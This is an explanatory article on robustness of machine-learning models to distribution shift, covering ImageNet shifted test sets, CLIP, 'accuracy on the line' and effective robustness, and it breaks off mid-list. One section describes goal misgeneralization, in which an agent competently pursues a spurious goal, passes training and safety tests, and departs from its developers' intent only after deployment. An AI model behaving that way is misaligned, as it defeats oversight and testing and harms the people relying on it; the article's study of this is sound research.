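# Model Size Versus Data Diversity as the Source of Robustness to Distribution Shift

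## Distribution shift, spurious cues and spurious goals

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a machine-learning model learned from and the data on which people test or use it. Models usually lose accuracy under such a shift, and the loss can be large. In *The Many Faces of Robustness*, Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues (2020) tested ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier. It named the object correctly in 92% of ordinary photographs, but in only 36% of paintings, toys, embroideries and other renditions of the same kinds of object. Models also lose accuracy in practical use. The same paper mentions health workers in Thailand who found that a classifier for diabetic eye disease, tuned in the laboratory, did worse in the field.

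A model is robust to the extent that it keeps its accuracy when the data change. Larger models and more varied training data are two leading explanations for robustness. Which one is responsible matters to engineers, and it also bears on the AI safety question of whether a more capable system will, after training, pursue the goal its developers intended or a different one that looked the same during training.

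### Accuracy in and out of distribution

Researchers describe the source of a dataset as a probability distribution $D$ over pairs $(x, y)$, where $x$ is an input, such as a photograph, and $y$ is its correct label. The accuracy of a model $f$ on that source is the probability that it gets the label right:

$$\mathrm{acc}_D(f) = \Pr_{(x,y)\sim D}\,[f(x) = y].$$

Researchers can't observe this probability directly, so they estimate it from a finite test set. In-distribution (ID) accuracy is accuracy on a reference test set, usually one from the same source as the training data. Out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy is accuracy on a test set from a different source but for the same task. The task must be the same because a model that never learned the word "harpsichord" would fail on harpsichords for reasons unrelated to robustness.

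Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, call a shift natural if the test images are unmodified, such as photographs taken in another country or with another camera. They call it synthetic if someone has altered existing images to test robustness, for example by adding random noise, blur or simulated fog. Synthetic shifts are convenient because anyone can apply them to any image and control their strength exactly, but Taori and colleagues found that robustness to them predicts robustness to natural shifts weakly at best.

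Hendrycks and colleagues dispute part of this. When they trained ResNet-50 on artificially distorted copies of its training images, its error on the artistic renditions fell from 64% to 53%, so artificial distortions did help with a natural shift. Similar methods did little to reduce error on photographs of French shop fronts when the training photographs came from North America. These methods seem to help with changes in texture and surface appearance, but not with differences in the things photographed. Natural shifts are the kind that deployed systems encounter, and most of the evidence on model size and training data concerns these shifts.

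### ImageNet and its shifted test sets

Much of that evidence uses ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted by the object they show. The version in common use dates from a 2012 competition and has about 1.28 million training images in 1,000 categories, plus 50,000 test images. ImageNet's makers collected images from the photo-sharing site Flickr, among other sources, and paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to confirm that each image matched its category. They told the workers to accept only photographs, not paintings or drawings, so a classifier trained on ImageNet has very few examples of how objects look in artwork.

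Five further test sets ask for the same categories, or some of them, under different conditions:

- ImageNetV2 is an attempt to make the ImageNet test set a second time. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, went back to Flickr, took images from a similar period, gave workers the original instructions and ended up with 10,000 new photographs.
- ImageNet-R holds 30,000 renditions (cartoons, origami, tattoos, sculptures and so on) of 200 ImageNet categories. It is the source of the 36% figure above.
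- ImageNet-Sketch, from Wang, Ge and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Robust Global Representations by Penalizing Local Predictive Power*, consists of sketches and matches the ImageNet test set in categories and size.
- ObjectNet has 50,000 photographs that workers took in their own homes, following instructions that randomized the object's rotation, its background and the camera's viewpoint. Of its 313 categories, 113 overlap with ImageNet's.
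- ImageNet-A contains 7,500 unmodified photographs that ResNet-50 gets wrong. Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Adversarial Examples*, downloaded many images per category, deleted those the network classified correctly, and chose clear pictures by hand from the rest. They started with 81,413 pictures of dragonflies and kept 80.

ImageNetV2 is the mildest of the five and in some ways the most instructive, because its makers were trying to change nothing. Models still lost 11 to 14 percentage points on it. To find out why, Recht and colleagues split the change in error into three parts. Write $L$ for the error rate, $S$ and $S'$ for the old and new test sets, and $D$ and $D'$ for the sources behind them:

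$$L_S - L_{S'} = (L_S - L_D) + (L_D - L_{D'}) + (L_{D'} - L_{S'}).$$

The last term is sampling luck, and with 10,000 images it comes to about one point either way. The term $L_S - L_D$ measures how much a decade of tuning on the same test images had inflated the models' scores. If tuning had caused the drop, the newest models, which had the most tuning behind them, should have dropped most, and they did not. That leaves the middle term, a real difference between the sources. Recht and colleagues could recover the old accuracies almost exactly by keeping only the easiest of their candidate images, which suggests that a small change in how workers filtered the images caused most of the drop. A later re-weighting, which Hendrycks and colleagues cite, puts the corrected drop at only 3.6 points, so the size of this shift is open to argument. Taori and colleagues report that people do about equally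 well on both versions.

Accuracy falls further on the other test sets. *ObjectNet*, by Barbu, Mayo and colleagues, reports a 40–45% drop on its test set relative to performance on other benchmarks. DenseNet-121, which was not used to select the ImageNet-A images, classifies about 2% of them correctly, compared with roughly 90% for the graduate students who assembled the set. ImageNet-A counts as a natural shift because nobody altered the images, but its makers chose images that ResNet-50 misclassified, so another model's score may partly reflect how far it shares ResNet-50's weaknesses.

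### How CLIP learns and classifies

An ordinary ImageNet classifier learns from images with category labels and can answer only with one of its 1,000 categories. CLIP, short for Contrastive Language–Image Pre-training, learns from images and the text that accompanies them on the web. According to *CLIP*, OpenAI's introduction to the model, the full ImageNet dataset needed more than 25,000 workers to label 14 million images, whereas captions already exist in enormous numbers. CLIP's training set had 400 million image-text pairs.

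The model has two networks, an image encoder that turns a picture into a list of numbers and a text encoder that turns a caption into another list of the same length. A simple calculation on the two lists scores how similar the picture and caption are. During training, the model receives an image and 32,768 text snippets and has to pick out the one that accompanied the image. The training procedure adjusts both networks so that true pairs score higher than mismatched ones, which is why the name includes "contrastive". To do well, the encoders have to capture a wide range of visual concepts and connect them to words.

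Classification then needs no further training. To tell dogs from cats, a user writes the texts "a photo of a dog" and "a photo of a cat", runs both through the text encoder, and checks which one lies closer to the picture. In symbols, with $g$ for the image encoder, $h$ for the text encoder and $t_c$ for the text that describes category $c$, the answer is

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_c \; \mathrm{sim}\big(g(x),\, h(t_c)\big).$$

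Researchers call this zero-shot classification because the model has had zero labelled examples from the dataset. With 1,000 such texts, CLIP becomes an ImageNet classifier, and OpenAI reports that it matched the original ResNet-50 on ImageNet without using any of the 1.28 million labelled images. Results can depend on how the texts are worded, and users sometimes need trial and error to find wording that works well.

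CLIP's training data does not come from ImageNet, so its zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet is not literally "in-distribution". Researchers still use ImageNet as the reference test set because they need a common basis for comparing models. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) reports that CLIP's accuracy drops 6 points from ImageNet to ImageNetV2, compared with 12 points for most ImageNet models.

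### Spurious cues and spurious goals

A model that has learned something about objects can still fail when the background changes, often because it has also learned a spurious cue, a feature that predicts the label in training but is not what the label means. Wang and colleagues give the example of telling a tortoise from a sea turtle. A person might look at the feet or at the shell, which is domed in a tortoise and flat in a sea turtle. But people mostly photograph sea turtles in the sea and tortoises on land, so a classifier can get most pictures right by checking for water, and it will then mislabel a tortoise in the surf as a sea turtle.

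An ordinary accuracy score can't identify such a classifier. If every training and ID test photograph shows the animal in its usual place, the shell and the water predict the label equally well. A distinguishing example would separate them. This is a training case in which the spurious cue and the intended feature call for different outputs, such as a tortoise at sea with the label "tortoise". A handful of these among thousands of ordinary pictures may have little effect, since a model that relies on the water would get only that handful wrong.

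Real classifiers also rely on spurious cues. Hendrycks and colleagues looked through tens of thousands of candidate images for ImageNet-A and reported that networks associate snow with shovels, dumpsters with garbage trucks, and hummingbird feeders with hummingbirds. ObjectNet's random backgrounds are meant to break associations like these.

Agents, which are systems that choose actions to pursue a goal, face a version of the same problem. Developers often train an agent by rewarding it when it does what they want. A goal is spurious if pursuing it earns about as much reward in training as pursuing the intended goal, but leads to different behavior elsewhere. In one experiment, an agent trained on video-game levels where the coin was always at the far end learned to run to the end of the level rather than to the coin.

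This failure is called goal misgeneralization. The system competently pursues a spurious goal in new situations even though the training reward was correct, as it was in the coin game. If developers reward the wrong thing, they have instead misspecified the goal, and they can in principle fix the reward. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) lists goal misgeneralization among the ways people could lose control of powerful agents. It is hard to catch because, by that paper's definition, the system behaves as intended in training and safety testing and departs from the intention only after deployment. A safety test built from the same kinds of situation as the training set misses the spurious goal for the same reason that an ID test set full of tortoises on land misses a spurious cue.

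Spurious cues and spurious goals also differ in their consequences. A classifier that relies on water just misclassifies a tortoise, whereas an agent with a spurious goal keeps all of its skill and uses it to pursue the wrong goal. Image classifiers do not pursue goals in any ordinary sense, so applying findings about their spurious cues to spurious goals requires a further argument.

### Parameters, examples and variety

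The question is whether robustness to distribution shift comes from more parameters or from more varied data, and what the answer implies for the hope that larger models will drop spurious goals. The hope is roughly that a larger model will better understand what its developers meant, and so will be less likely to adopt a goal that merely coincided with it. If size alone makes image models robust, that is some encouragement. If robustness comes mostly from varied data, someone has to supply situations in which the intended goal and the spurious ones would lead to different behavior, because a larger network will not supply them.

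The word "scale" obscures the difference because people use it for at least three things. Model size is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network that training sets. Dataset size is the number of training examples. Data diversity is the range of domains, contexts and combinations that the examples cover, where a domain is a group of data with a common style or origin, such as photographs or sketches. Adding a few thousand images of tortoises in ponds, bathtubs and cartoons would barely change dataset size but would greatly change which cues work, whereas a million more photographs of tortoises on land would still include none in water. Barbu and colleagues complain that their field has relied almost entirely on dataset size to remove accidental correlations, even though the datasets' sources are themselves biased.

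Model size, data quantity and data diversity usually grow together in practice. A company that pays for a bigger network tends to train it on more data, and the easiest way to get much more data is to collect it from more places. Even researchers who try to separate hypotheses can end up combining these factors. Hendrycks and colleagues test "larger models" separately from pretraining, but their pretraining hypothesis concerns datasets that are both larger and more diverse. A dataset can be larger without being more diverse, and Taori and colleagues found that some models trained on 100 times as much data as ImageNet gained no robustness from it.

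A simple comparison between CLIP and a standard ImageNet classifier such as ResNet-50 cannot show what makes CLIP robust, because the two differ in several ways at once. CLIP was trained on roughly 300 times as many images, from a much wider range of sources, with captions instead of labels and a different training objective. Its most accurate versions also use a different network design. Fang and colleagues list five possible causes of CLIP's robustness, not counting architecture and model size, which CLIP's developers had already examined.

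Controlled experiments can separate the effects of model size and training data by changing one thing at a time. Researchers can train networks of different sizes on identical images. They can also train the same network on a random fraction of a dataset, which reduces the number of examples without changing their source, or keep the method fixed and use images from a different source. Diversity is harder to vary in a controlled way because it can't be counted as parameters and examples can. Experimenters mostly compare one source of images with another, and then have to work out which difference between the two mattered.

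## Accuracy on the line: how ordinary accuracy predicts accuracy under shift

### Two replications

Recht and colleagues rebuilt the ImageNet test set as ImageNetV2 and measured how much accuracy dropped. They also plotted each model's accuracy on the old photographs against its accuracy on the new ones, and the points lay close to a straight line. A model's ordinary accuracy usually predicted its accuracy on ImageNetV2 to within a point or two.

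They ran the same experiment on CIFAR-10, a dataset of very small pictures in ten categories. For the new test set they took 2,000 pictures from Tiny Images, the larger collection behind the original, and two of the researchers did the labelling that paid students had done the first time. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points. The fitted lines were

$$\mathrm{acc}_{\text{new}} = 1.69\,\mathrm{acc}_{\text{old}} - 72.7\% \quad\text{(CIFAR-10)},$$

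$$\mathrm{acc}_{\text{new}} = 1.11\,\mathrm{acc}_{\text{old}} - 20.2\% \quad\text{(ImageNet)}.$$

The ranking of the models hardly changed. AlexNet, an early deep network, came 64th on both ImageNet test sets, and the best model on the old test set came third on the new one. Both slopes are greater than 1, so more accurate models lost less accuracy. On CIFAR-10, the top model fell from 98.4% to 95.5%, while a method from before the deep learning era fell from 85.6% to 73.1%.

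A straight line in plain percentages can't be right everywhere, though. The CIFAR-10 formula predicts zero accuracy for a model that scored 43% on the old test set, but random guessing among ten categories gets 10%. The ImageNet formula also underestimates accuracy at the low end. One older method scored 35% on the old test set and 24% on the new one, where the formula predicts about 19%.

### The probit scale and 3,000 models

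Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, fixed this problem with a change of scale and then asked how far the pattern extends beyond replicated test sets. For each pair of data sources they followed the same procedure:

1. Train many models on data from the first source, varying the architecture, the training algorithm, the random seed and the number of examples.
2. Measure each model's accuracy on one test set from the first source (ID) and on another from the second (OOD).
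3. Plot the two accuracies against each other, one point per model, with both axes on the probit scale.

The probit of an accuracy $p$ is $\Phi^{-1}(p)$, where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$. An accuracy of 50% has a probit of 0, 84% has a probit of about 1, and 97.7% has a probit of about 2. The scale has no upper or lower limit, so a line on it never predicts an accuracy below zero or above 100%. It also stretches the ends of the range, so going from 98% to 99% covers about the same distance as going from 50% to 61%. This makes some sense, since a model at 98% must eliminate half its remaining errors to reach 99%. The logit, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, has much the same effect.

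Miller's group trained more than 3,000 models and ran more than 100,000 evaluations on them and their intermediate versions. The table below gives the number of models and the $R^2$ for some of the pairs. $R^2$ is the share of the variation in OOD results that the line accounts for, and a perfect fit has an $R^2$ of 1.

| Training data | Shifted test data | Models | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2, another replication | 1,060 | 0.997 |
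| CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10, the same categories with images from ImageNet | 949 | 0.991 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 with simulated fog | 790 | 0.990 |
| ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | 219 | 0.996 |
| YCB-Objects, rendered objects | The same objects with altered light and texture | 39 | 0.975 |
| FMoW-WILDS, satellite images from 2002–2013 | Satellite images from 2016–2018 | 162 | 0.984 |
| iWildCam-WILDS, pretrained on ImageNet | Photographs from new camera traps | 66 | 0.881 |
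| iWildCam-WILDS, trained from scratch | Photographs from new camera traps | 63 | 0.536 |

The satellite and camera-trap results matter most for practical use because those shifts come from real applications. The satellite test is also demanding, since it scores each model on the region of the world where it does worst. The camera-trap fit is much looser, with the line accounting for only about half the variation among models trained from scratch.

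The relationship holds across a wide range of models as well as shifts. Nearest-neighbor classifiers, which label an image by finding the most similar training image, lie on the same CIFAR-10.2 line as modern convolutional networks. So do kernel machines, an older family of classifiers.

Older theory does not predict this. Its standard guarantee has the form $|\mathrm{acc}_D(f) - \mathrm{acc}_{D'}(f)| \le d(D, D')$, where $d$ measures how much the two distributions differ. This inequality confines the points to a band around the diagonal where both accuracies are equal. If the distributions differ a lot, the band is wide enough for two models with the same ID accuracy to have very different OOD accuracies. In the experiments, the points lie clearly below the diagonal but still form a narrow line.

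Miller and colleagues turned the pattern into a conjecture that others could refute. For shifts such as ImageNet to ImageNetV2, it holds that some slope $a$ and offset $b$ satisfy

$$\big|\,\Phi\big(a\,\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_D(f)) + b\big) - \mathrm{acc}_{D'}(f)\,\big| \le 1\%$$

for every model $f$ that someone trains in the ordinary way, by minimizing average error on data from $D$. If the conjecture is true for a shift, then choosing the best model for the shifted data comes down to choosing the best model on the ordinary test set.

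### Moving along the line

Suppose the line for some shift were

$$\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{OOD}}) = 0.9\,\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{ID}}) - 0.35.$$

These numbers are invented for illustration and don't come from any dataset. Three models on the line would have the following accuracies:

| ID accuracy | Probit of ID accuracy | Probit of OOD accuracy | OOD accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
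| 75% | 0.67 | 0.26 | 60% | 15 points |
| 90% | 1.28 | 0.80 | 79% | 11 points |
| 99% | 2.33 | 1.74 | 96% | 3 points |

The gap between ID and OOD accuracy falls from 15 points to 3, although all three models lie on the same line. The last model has a smaller gap than the first because its ID accuracy is higher, not because it learned a special resistance to the shift. Someone who compared only those two models could miss this.

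On the invented line, each additional point of ID accuracy adds about 1.25 points of OOD accuracy between 75% and 90% ID, and almost 1.9 points between 90% and 99%. In the replications, Recht's CIFAR-10 models all scored above 80% on the old test set, whereas the ImageNet models scored between 21% and 83%. At least part of the difference between the CIFAR-10 slope of 1.69 and the ImageNet slope of 1.11 may therefore come from the models' different accuracy ranges.

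Miller and colleagues also varied the number of parameters in several families of CIFAR-10 models, along with other settings such as the training algorithm and the strength of regularization (a penalty that discourages overly complicated solutions). The new models fell on the original line, with an $R^2$ of 0.99. They then tested each network after every pass through the training data, and the partly trained networks fell on the line as well. They also trained models on random subsets of between 1% and 80% of the images. Models trained on less data were less accurate, but their ID accuracy still predicted their OOD accuracy along the same line. The same held on CINIC-10, simulated fog, the rendered objects and the satellite images.

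So a bigger network, a longer training run or more examples from the same source can improve OOD accuracy, sometimes by a lot, but ID accuracy rises with it at the rate given by the line. To test whether a method adds robustness beyond this, researchers therefore measure effective robustness, which is how far a model lies above the line. The random subsets test only the effect of more data of the same kind, not of more varied data. The experiments also varied several settings besides size, and they used relatively small image classifiers.

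A model can also move off the line without improving. If the invented model with 99% ID and 96% OOD accuracy answered at random half the time on a task with 1,000 categories, its accuracies would fall to about 50% and 48%. The line predicts only 36% OOD accuracy at 50% ID, so the altered model would lie 12 points above it despite being worse than the original on both tests. Miller and colleagues knew of no other way to break the pattern substantially on shifts like CIFAR-10.1, the first CIFAR-10 replication, using only ID training data. They suspected that a stronger conjecture might hold for all "useful" models, but could not state it precisely.

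### A Gaussian account of the line

Why should such different models obey one rule? Miller and colleagues offer a simple mathematical setting in which a line appears and in which one can see what would destroy it. There are two equally common classes, $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, and each input $x$ is a list of $d$ numbers. Inputs of class $y$ scatter around the point $y\mu$ with the same spread $\sigma$ in every direction:

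$$x \mid y \sim \mathcal{N}(y\mu,\ \sigma^2 I).$$

A linear classifier has a list of weights $\theta$ and answers with the sign of $\theta^\top x$. It is correct when $y\,\theta^\top x$ is positive. That quantity follows a normal distribution with mean $\theta^\top\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma\lVert\theta\rVert$, so the classifier's accuracy is

$$\mathrm{acc}_D(\theta) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\theta^\top \mu}{\sigma\lVert\theta\rVert}\right).$$

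The fraction inside $\Phi$ is the classifier's margin, which is the distance from the center of a class to the decision boundary in units of the spread. The probit is the inverse of $\Phi$, so applying it to the accuracy gives the margin. This makes the probit the natural scale for accuracy in this setting.

Now let the data shift. The new centers and spread are

$$\mu' = \alpha\mu + \beta\Delta, \qquad \sigma' = \gamma\sigma.$$

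Here $\alpha$ stretches or shrinks the separation between the classes and $\gamma$ changes the spread. The term $\beta\Delta$ moves the centers a distance $\beta$ in a random direction $\Delta$, a vector of length 1. Putting $\mu'$ and $\sigma'$ into the accuracy formula and taking the probit gives

$$\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_{D'}(\theta)) = \frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_D(\theta)) + \frac{\beta}{\gamma\sigma}\cdot\frac{\theta^\top\Delta}{\lVert\theta\rVert}.$$

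The first term on the right is a line with slope $\alpha/\gamma$. If the shift brings the classes closer together or makes each class more spread out, the slope is below 1 and accuracy falls. The slope depends only on the two data sources, so training can change $\theta$, and with it the ID accuracy, but not $\alpha$ or $\gamma$.

The second term is the deviation from the line. Its last factor is the cosine of the angle between the weights and the shift direction. In a space of many dimensions, two unrelated directions are almost always close to perpendicular, so this cosine is close to zero. A standard inequality makes this exact. If $\theta$ is independent of $\Delta$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$

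$$\left|\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_{D'}(\theta)) - \frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_D(\theta))\right| \le \frac{\beta}{\gamma\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{2\log(2/\delta)}{d}}.$$

With 100,000 dimensions, as in the paper's simulation, the cosine stays below about 0.009 in at least 95% of cases. With 100 dimensions, the corresponding bound is 0.27, so the points could scatter widely.

The account assumes two classes with round, bell-shaped clouds of data, a linear classifier, many dimensions, and a shift unrelated to the classifier. Real photographs don't fit these assumptions, and deep networks aren't linear. In the simulation, nearest-neighbor and random-forest classifiers also fell on the predicted line, although the proof doesn't cover them. The derived line has no offset, so a model with 50% accuracy on one source has 50% on the other, whereas the conjecture for real data allows an offset.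 The account shows that a line can arise without any special property of neural networks, but it doesn't explain why CIFAR-10 and satellite images produce one.

The theoretical model is most useful for showing when classifiers depart from the line. If an adversary picks $\Delta$ after seeing the weights, the cosine can be large and the classifier can fall far below the line. A classifier can also leave the line if it has learned from other data that contain information about $\Delta$, because its weights are then no longer independent of the shift. When the researchers simulated this by adding 50 or 100 examples from a source that resembled the shifted one, OOD accuracy rose and ID accuracy fell. In the theoretical model, then, data from a new source can lift a classifier above the line, while more data from the old source cannot.

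### Shifts without a clear line

The Gaussian account correctly predicted one failure. Suppose the original spread is larger in some directions than in others, as $\Sigma$ describes, and the shift adds random noise of equal strength $\tau$ in every direction. The two margins are now

$$\frac{\theta^\top\mu}{\sqrt{\theta^\top\Sigma\theta}} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{\theta^\top\mu}{\sqrt{\theta^\top\Sigma\theta + \tau^2\lVert\theta\rVert^2}}.$$

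Their ratio depends on $\theta$, so two classifiers with the same ID accuracy can have different OOD accuracies. A classifier that relies on directions where the original data vary little does well on those data but loses accuracy when noise is added in those directions. When Miller and colleagues added ordinary Gaussian noise to CIFAR-10 images, the $R^2$ was only 0.44. They then gave the noise the same covariance as the images, which in theory should restore the line, and the $R^2$ rose to 0.93. This is good evidence for the account, at least for this kind of shift.

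Camelyon17 is a more troubling exception because it comes from medicine. The task is to decide whether a small patch of breast-cancer tissue contains tumor, and the OOD patches come from a hospital that supplied no training data and stains and images tissue differently. Among models with 95% ID accuracy, OOD accuracy ranged from about 50%, which is chance, to about 95%. Averaging each kind of model over ten training runs did not remove the spread. Pretraining on ImageNet didn't strengthen the correlation. Strong data augmentation (training on randomly altered copies of the images) narrowed the spread considerably but didn't eliminate it. A hospital that chose among these models by ordinary accuracy would learn almost nothing about how well they'd work on another hospital's slides.

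One possible cause is that patches from the same slide look very similar, so thousands of test images may carry no more information than far fewer independent ones. Miller and colleagues imitated this on CIFAR-10 by making many slightly altered copies of each of a few images. Out-of-distribution results became more variable, and much more so when the copies were in the test set than when they were in the training set.

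An earlier version of the camera-trap dataset had a related problem. Camera traps take pictures in bursts, and the dataset's makers had randomly assigned individual pictures to the training set or the ID test set, so nearly identical pictures of the same animal ended up in both. Fine-tuned models all scored high on that ID test while their OOD scores varied widely, which made the plot nearly vertical. When the makers split the pictures by date instead, a clearer trend appeared. Some linear trends may therefore be missing because models can score high on the ID test by memorizing training examples.

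### Models that have seen other data

Pretraining offers a way to test whether data from elsewhere can move a model off the line. Miller and colleagues took networks already trained on ImageNet and fine-tuned them, meaning they continued training on data for the new task. On CIFAR-10 and the satellite images, the fine-tuned networks did better on both the ID and OOD tests but stayed on the line. On the camera-trap photographs, they followed a different line from networks trained from scratch. The researchers conjecture that pretraining helps with pictures from a new camera because ImageNet shows objects from many more viewpoints than a set of fixed cameras does, and that it helps less with satellite images because they are all taken from directly above. The choice of regularization also affected the camera-trap line.

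Networks trained only on ImageNet lay above the line on CIFAR-10.2. This makes sense, because neither CIFAR test set came from the distribution they were trained on. They were still somewhat less accurate on CIFAR-10.2 than on the original CIFAR-10 test set, so the new pictures are probably a little harder for current methods as well as different.

In zero-shot use, two versions of CLIP also lay slightly above the CIFAR-10 line, but below the trend of the ImageNet networks. On satellite images, CLIP with a newly trained final layer did not depart significantly from the ordinary line. Miller and colleagues think this may be because CLIP's web images include far more pictures of the everyday objects in CIFAR-10 than satellite photographs. If so, a large and varied dataset helps with a shift only to the extent that it contains data relevant to that shift.

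### Language models and more recent tests

The pattern also appears outside images, in question answering. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) includes 99 question-answering models from an earlier study, which had found that their F1 scores, a measure of how well an answer overlaps with the correct one, were often strongly linearly correlated across sources. Fitting the line requires labelled examples from the shifted source, but *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) describes a method that avoids the need for these labels. Researchers count how often two models give the same answer, first on ID data and then on OOD data. Where accuracies follow a line, these agreement rates tend to follow a line with the same slope and offset, so unlabelled data are enough to find the accuracy line.

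By 2025, some language researchers took the correlation between ordinary and shifted accuracy so much for granted that they removed it before looking for anything else. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) asks whether a language model that improves on one shifted test also improves on others. A plain correlation between two OOD scores would mostly reflect how good the model is in general, which the paper calls a "trivial (and arguably uninteresting)" source of correlation. The paper therefore predicts each OOD score from in-domain performance, subtracts the prediction, and correlates what remains.

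The most direct counterpart to the image experiments comes from Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, who examined more than 6,000 checkpoints, or saved stages of training, of language models. They measured loss instead of accuracy. Loss is a penalty that is small when the model gives high probability to the correct text, and unlike accuracy it registers progress even in models that still answer no better than chance. Across models with the same training data, the loss $L_y$ on one dataset followed from the loss $L_x$ on another according to

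$$L_y \approx K\,(L_x - E_x)^{\kappa} + E_y,$$

where $E_x$ and $E_y$ are the lowest losses that such a model could reach and $K$ and $\kappa$ are constants fitted to the results. This is a curve and not a straight line, but it serves the same purpose.

Mayilvahanan and colleagues then changed one factor at a time. Models of different sizes and context lengths (the amount of text a model takes in at once) stayed on the same curve, and switching from Llama to Mamba, which processes text very differently, moved the curve very little. Changing the training data moved it substantially. For example, two of their Llama models, each with 417 million parameters, had the same average loss of 3.58 on the general-text validation sets. On the downstream tasks, the model trained on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, had an average loss of 4.04, while the model trained on C4, a general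 collection of web text, had an average loss of 4.78.

Most of that difference comes from one test, the MMLU exam questions, where the losses were 2.24 and 5.33. The C4 model was slightly better on two everyday-reasoning tests. Educational pages are probably closer to exam questions than general web text is, so the result supports the claim that training data determine the curve but does not show that more diverse data are better. The study also had no matched ID and OOD test sets like those for images, and the main models the researchers trained were very small by current standards. They think size is unlikely to have an effect in much larger models but do not rule it out.

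How widely the line holds also depends on how closely the points must fit it. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues, 2025) audited leading OOD datasets and found that most still show accuracy on the line. But *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) counts any correlation above 0.3 as accuracy on the line, which corresponds to an $R^2$ of just 0.09. In that paper's tests of thousands of models, the correlation was 0.86 for chest X-rays and 0.89 for a set of wildlife photographs, or $R^2$ values of about 0.74 and 0.79. Both correlations are strong, but they leave far more room for models to differ than the 0.996 on ImageNetV2.

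Both 2025 papers also question whether a line shows that spurious cues do little harm. The audit argues that models that do better on ordinary data also do better on shifted data because most of the test sets don't change the spurious cues in a way that would hurt a model that relies on them. If the tortoises in the OOD photographs are still on land, a classifier that looks for water will do well on both tests and fall on the line. The second paper adds that a rising line for a whole test set can hide large groups of examples on which higher ID accuracy goes with lower OOD accuracy.

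## Effective robustness: accuracy beyond what the line predicts

Suppose one classifier gets 80% of ordinary photographs right and 75% of shifted ones, while another gets 90% and 76%. The second is better on both tests, but it loses 14 points under the shift and the first loses only 5. Taori and colleagues use this pair to argue that OOD accuracy alone is a poor measure of robustness, because it also rises when a model becomes more accurate in general. The size of the drop is no better a measure, because it shrinks as models on the line become more accurate. It is fairer to compare each model with ordinary models that have the same ID accuracy.

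### Effective and relative robustness

Let $\beta(x)$ be the OOD accuracy that the line gives for a model with ID accuracy $x$. The effective robustness of a model $f$ is the difference between its actual OOD accuracy and that baseline:

$$\rho(f) = \mathrm{acc}_{\text{OOD}}(f) - \beta(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{ID}}(f)).$$

A model on the line has $\rho = 0$. The invented line predicts 60% OOD accuracy for a model with 75% ID accuracy, so if that model gets 69% OOD, its $\rho$ is about +9 points. The line predicts 66% for the first classifier above and 79% for the second, so their $\rho$ values would be about +9 and −3 points.

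Relative robustness measures what a particular technique did to a particular model. If $f$ is the original model and $f'$ is the version with the technique, then

$$\tau(f') = \mathrm{acc}_{\text{OOD}}(f') - \mathrm{acc}_{\text{OOD}}(f).$$

The table below starts from a model on the invented line and shows three things that could happen to it.

| Change to the model | ID accuracy | OOD accuracy | Line predicts | $\rho$ | $\tau$ |
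|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 60% | 60% | 0 | – |
| A technique that helps only under the shift | 75% | 69% | 60% | +9 | +9 |
| More training data from the same source | 90% | 79% | 79% | 0 | +19 |
| Random guesses in place of half its answers | 37.5% | 30% | 26% | +4 | −30 |

Training on more data from the same source gives the largest $\tau$, but it only moves the model along the line. A model that has been reduced to random guessing has a positive $\rho$, even though it has become much worse. Taori and colleagues therefore consider a technique useful only if it makes both numbers positive.

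Both measures are in percentage points, so they have less room to increase when accuracy is already high. At 99% ID accuracy, the invented line predicts 96%, so $\rho$ cannot exceed 4 points, and a $\rho$ of 2 would mean that the model made half as many errors on the shifted data as the line predicts.

### What Taori and colleagues found in 204 models

Taori and colleagues evaluated 204 ImageNet models in 213 test conditions, for a total of about a billion predictions. The models included 78 standard ones, 86 that used a technique meant to add robustness, and 30 trained on much larger datasets. The techniques included adversarial training (training on images with tiny changes chosen to cause mistakes), other kinds of data augmentation, and changes to the network's architecture.

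The researchers fitted each baseline only to the standard models, on the logit scale, so that the techniques being tested could not affect the fit. For test sets with fewer categories than ImageNet, such as ObjectNet, they also recomputed ImageNet accuracy on just the shared categories. ImageNet-A consists of images that ResNet-50 misclassifies. Models less accurate than ResNet-50 score close to chance on it, while above that level each extra point on ImageNet comes with at least 8 points on ImageNet-A. A single line would fit this pattern badly, so the researchers used two line segments that meet at ResNet-50's accuracy.

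Most of the robustness techniques did little or nothing for natural shifts. On ImageNetV2, $\rho$ had a correlation of only 0.24 with robustness to synthetic distortions and −0.05 with robustness to adversarial attacks. A few kinds of augmentation helped on YTBB-Robust, a set of video frames. For instance, training ResNet-50 on JPEG-compressed images gave a $\rho$ of 5.4 points and a $\tau$ of 6.3. The same methods didn't help consistently on other natural shifts.

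The main exception was training on larger and more diverse datasets. On ImageNetV2, three kinds of model stood out among those more accurate than ResNet-50:

- a ResNet-152 trained on 11,000 ImageNet categories instead of 1,000, with a $\rho$ of 2.1 points;
- several ResNeXt networks trained on a billion Instagram images, with a $\rho$ of about 1.5 points;
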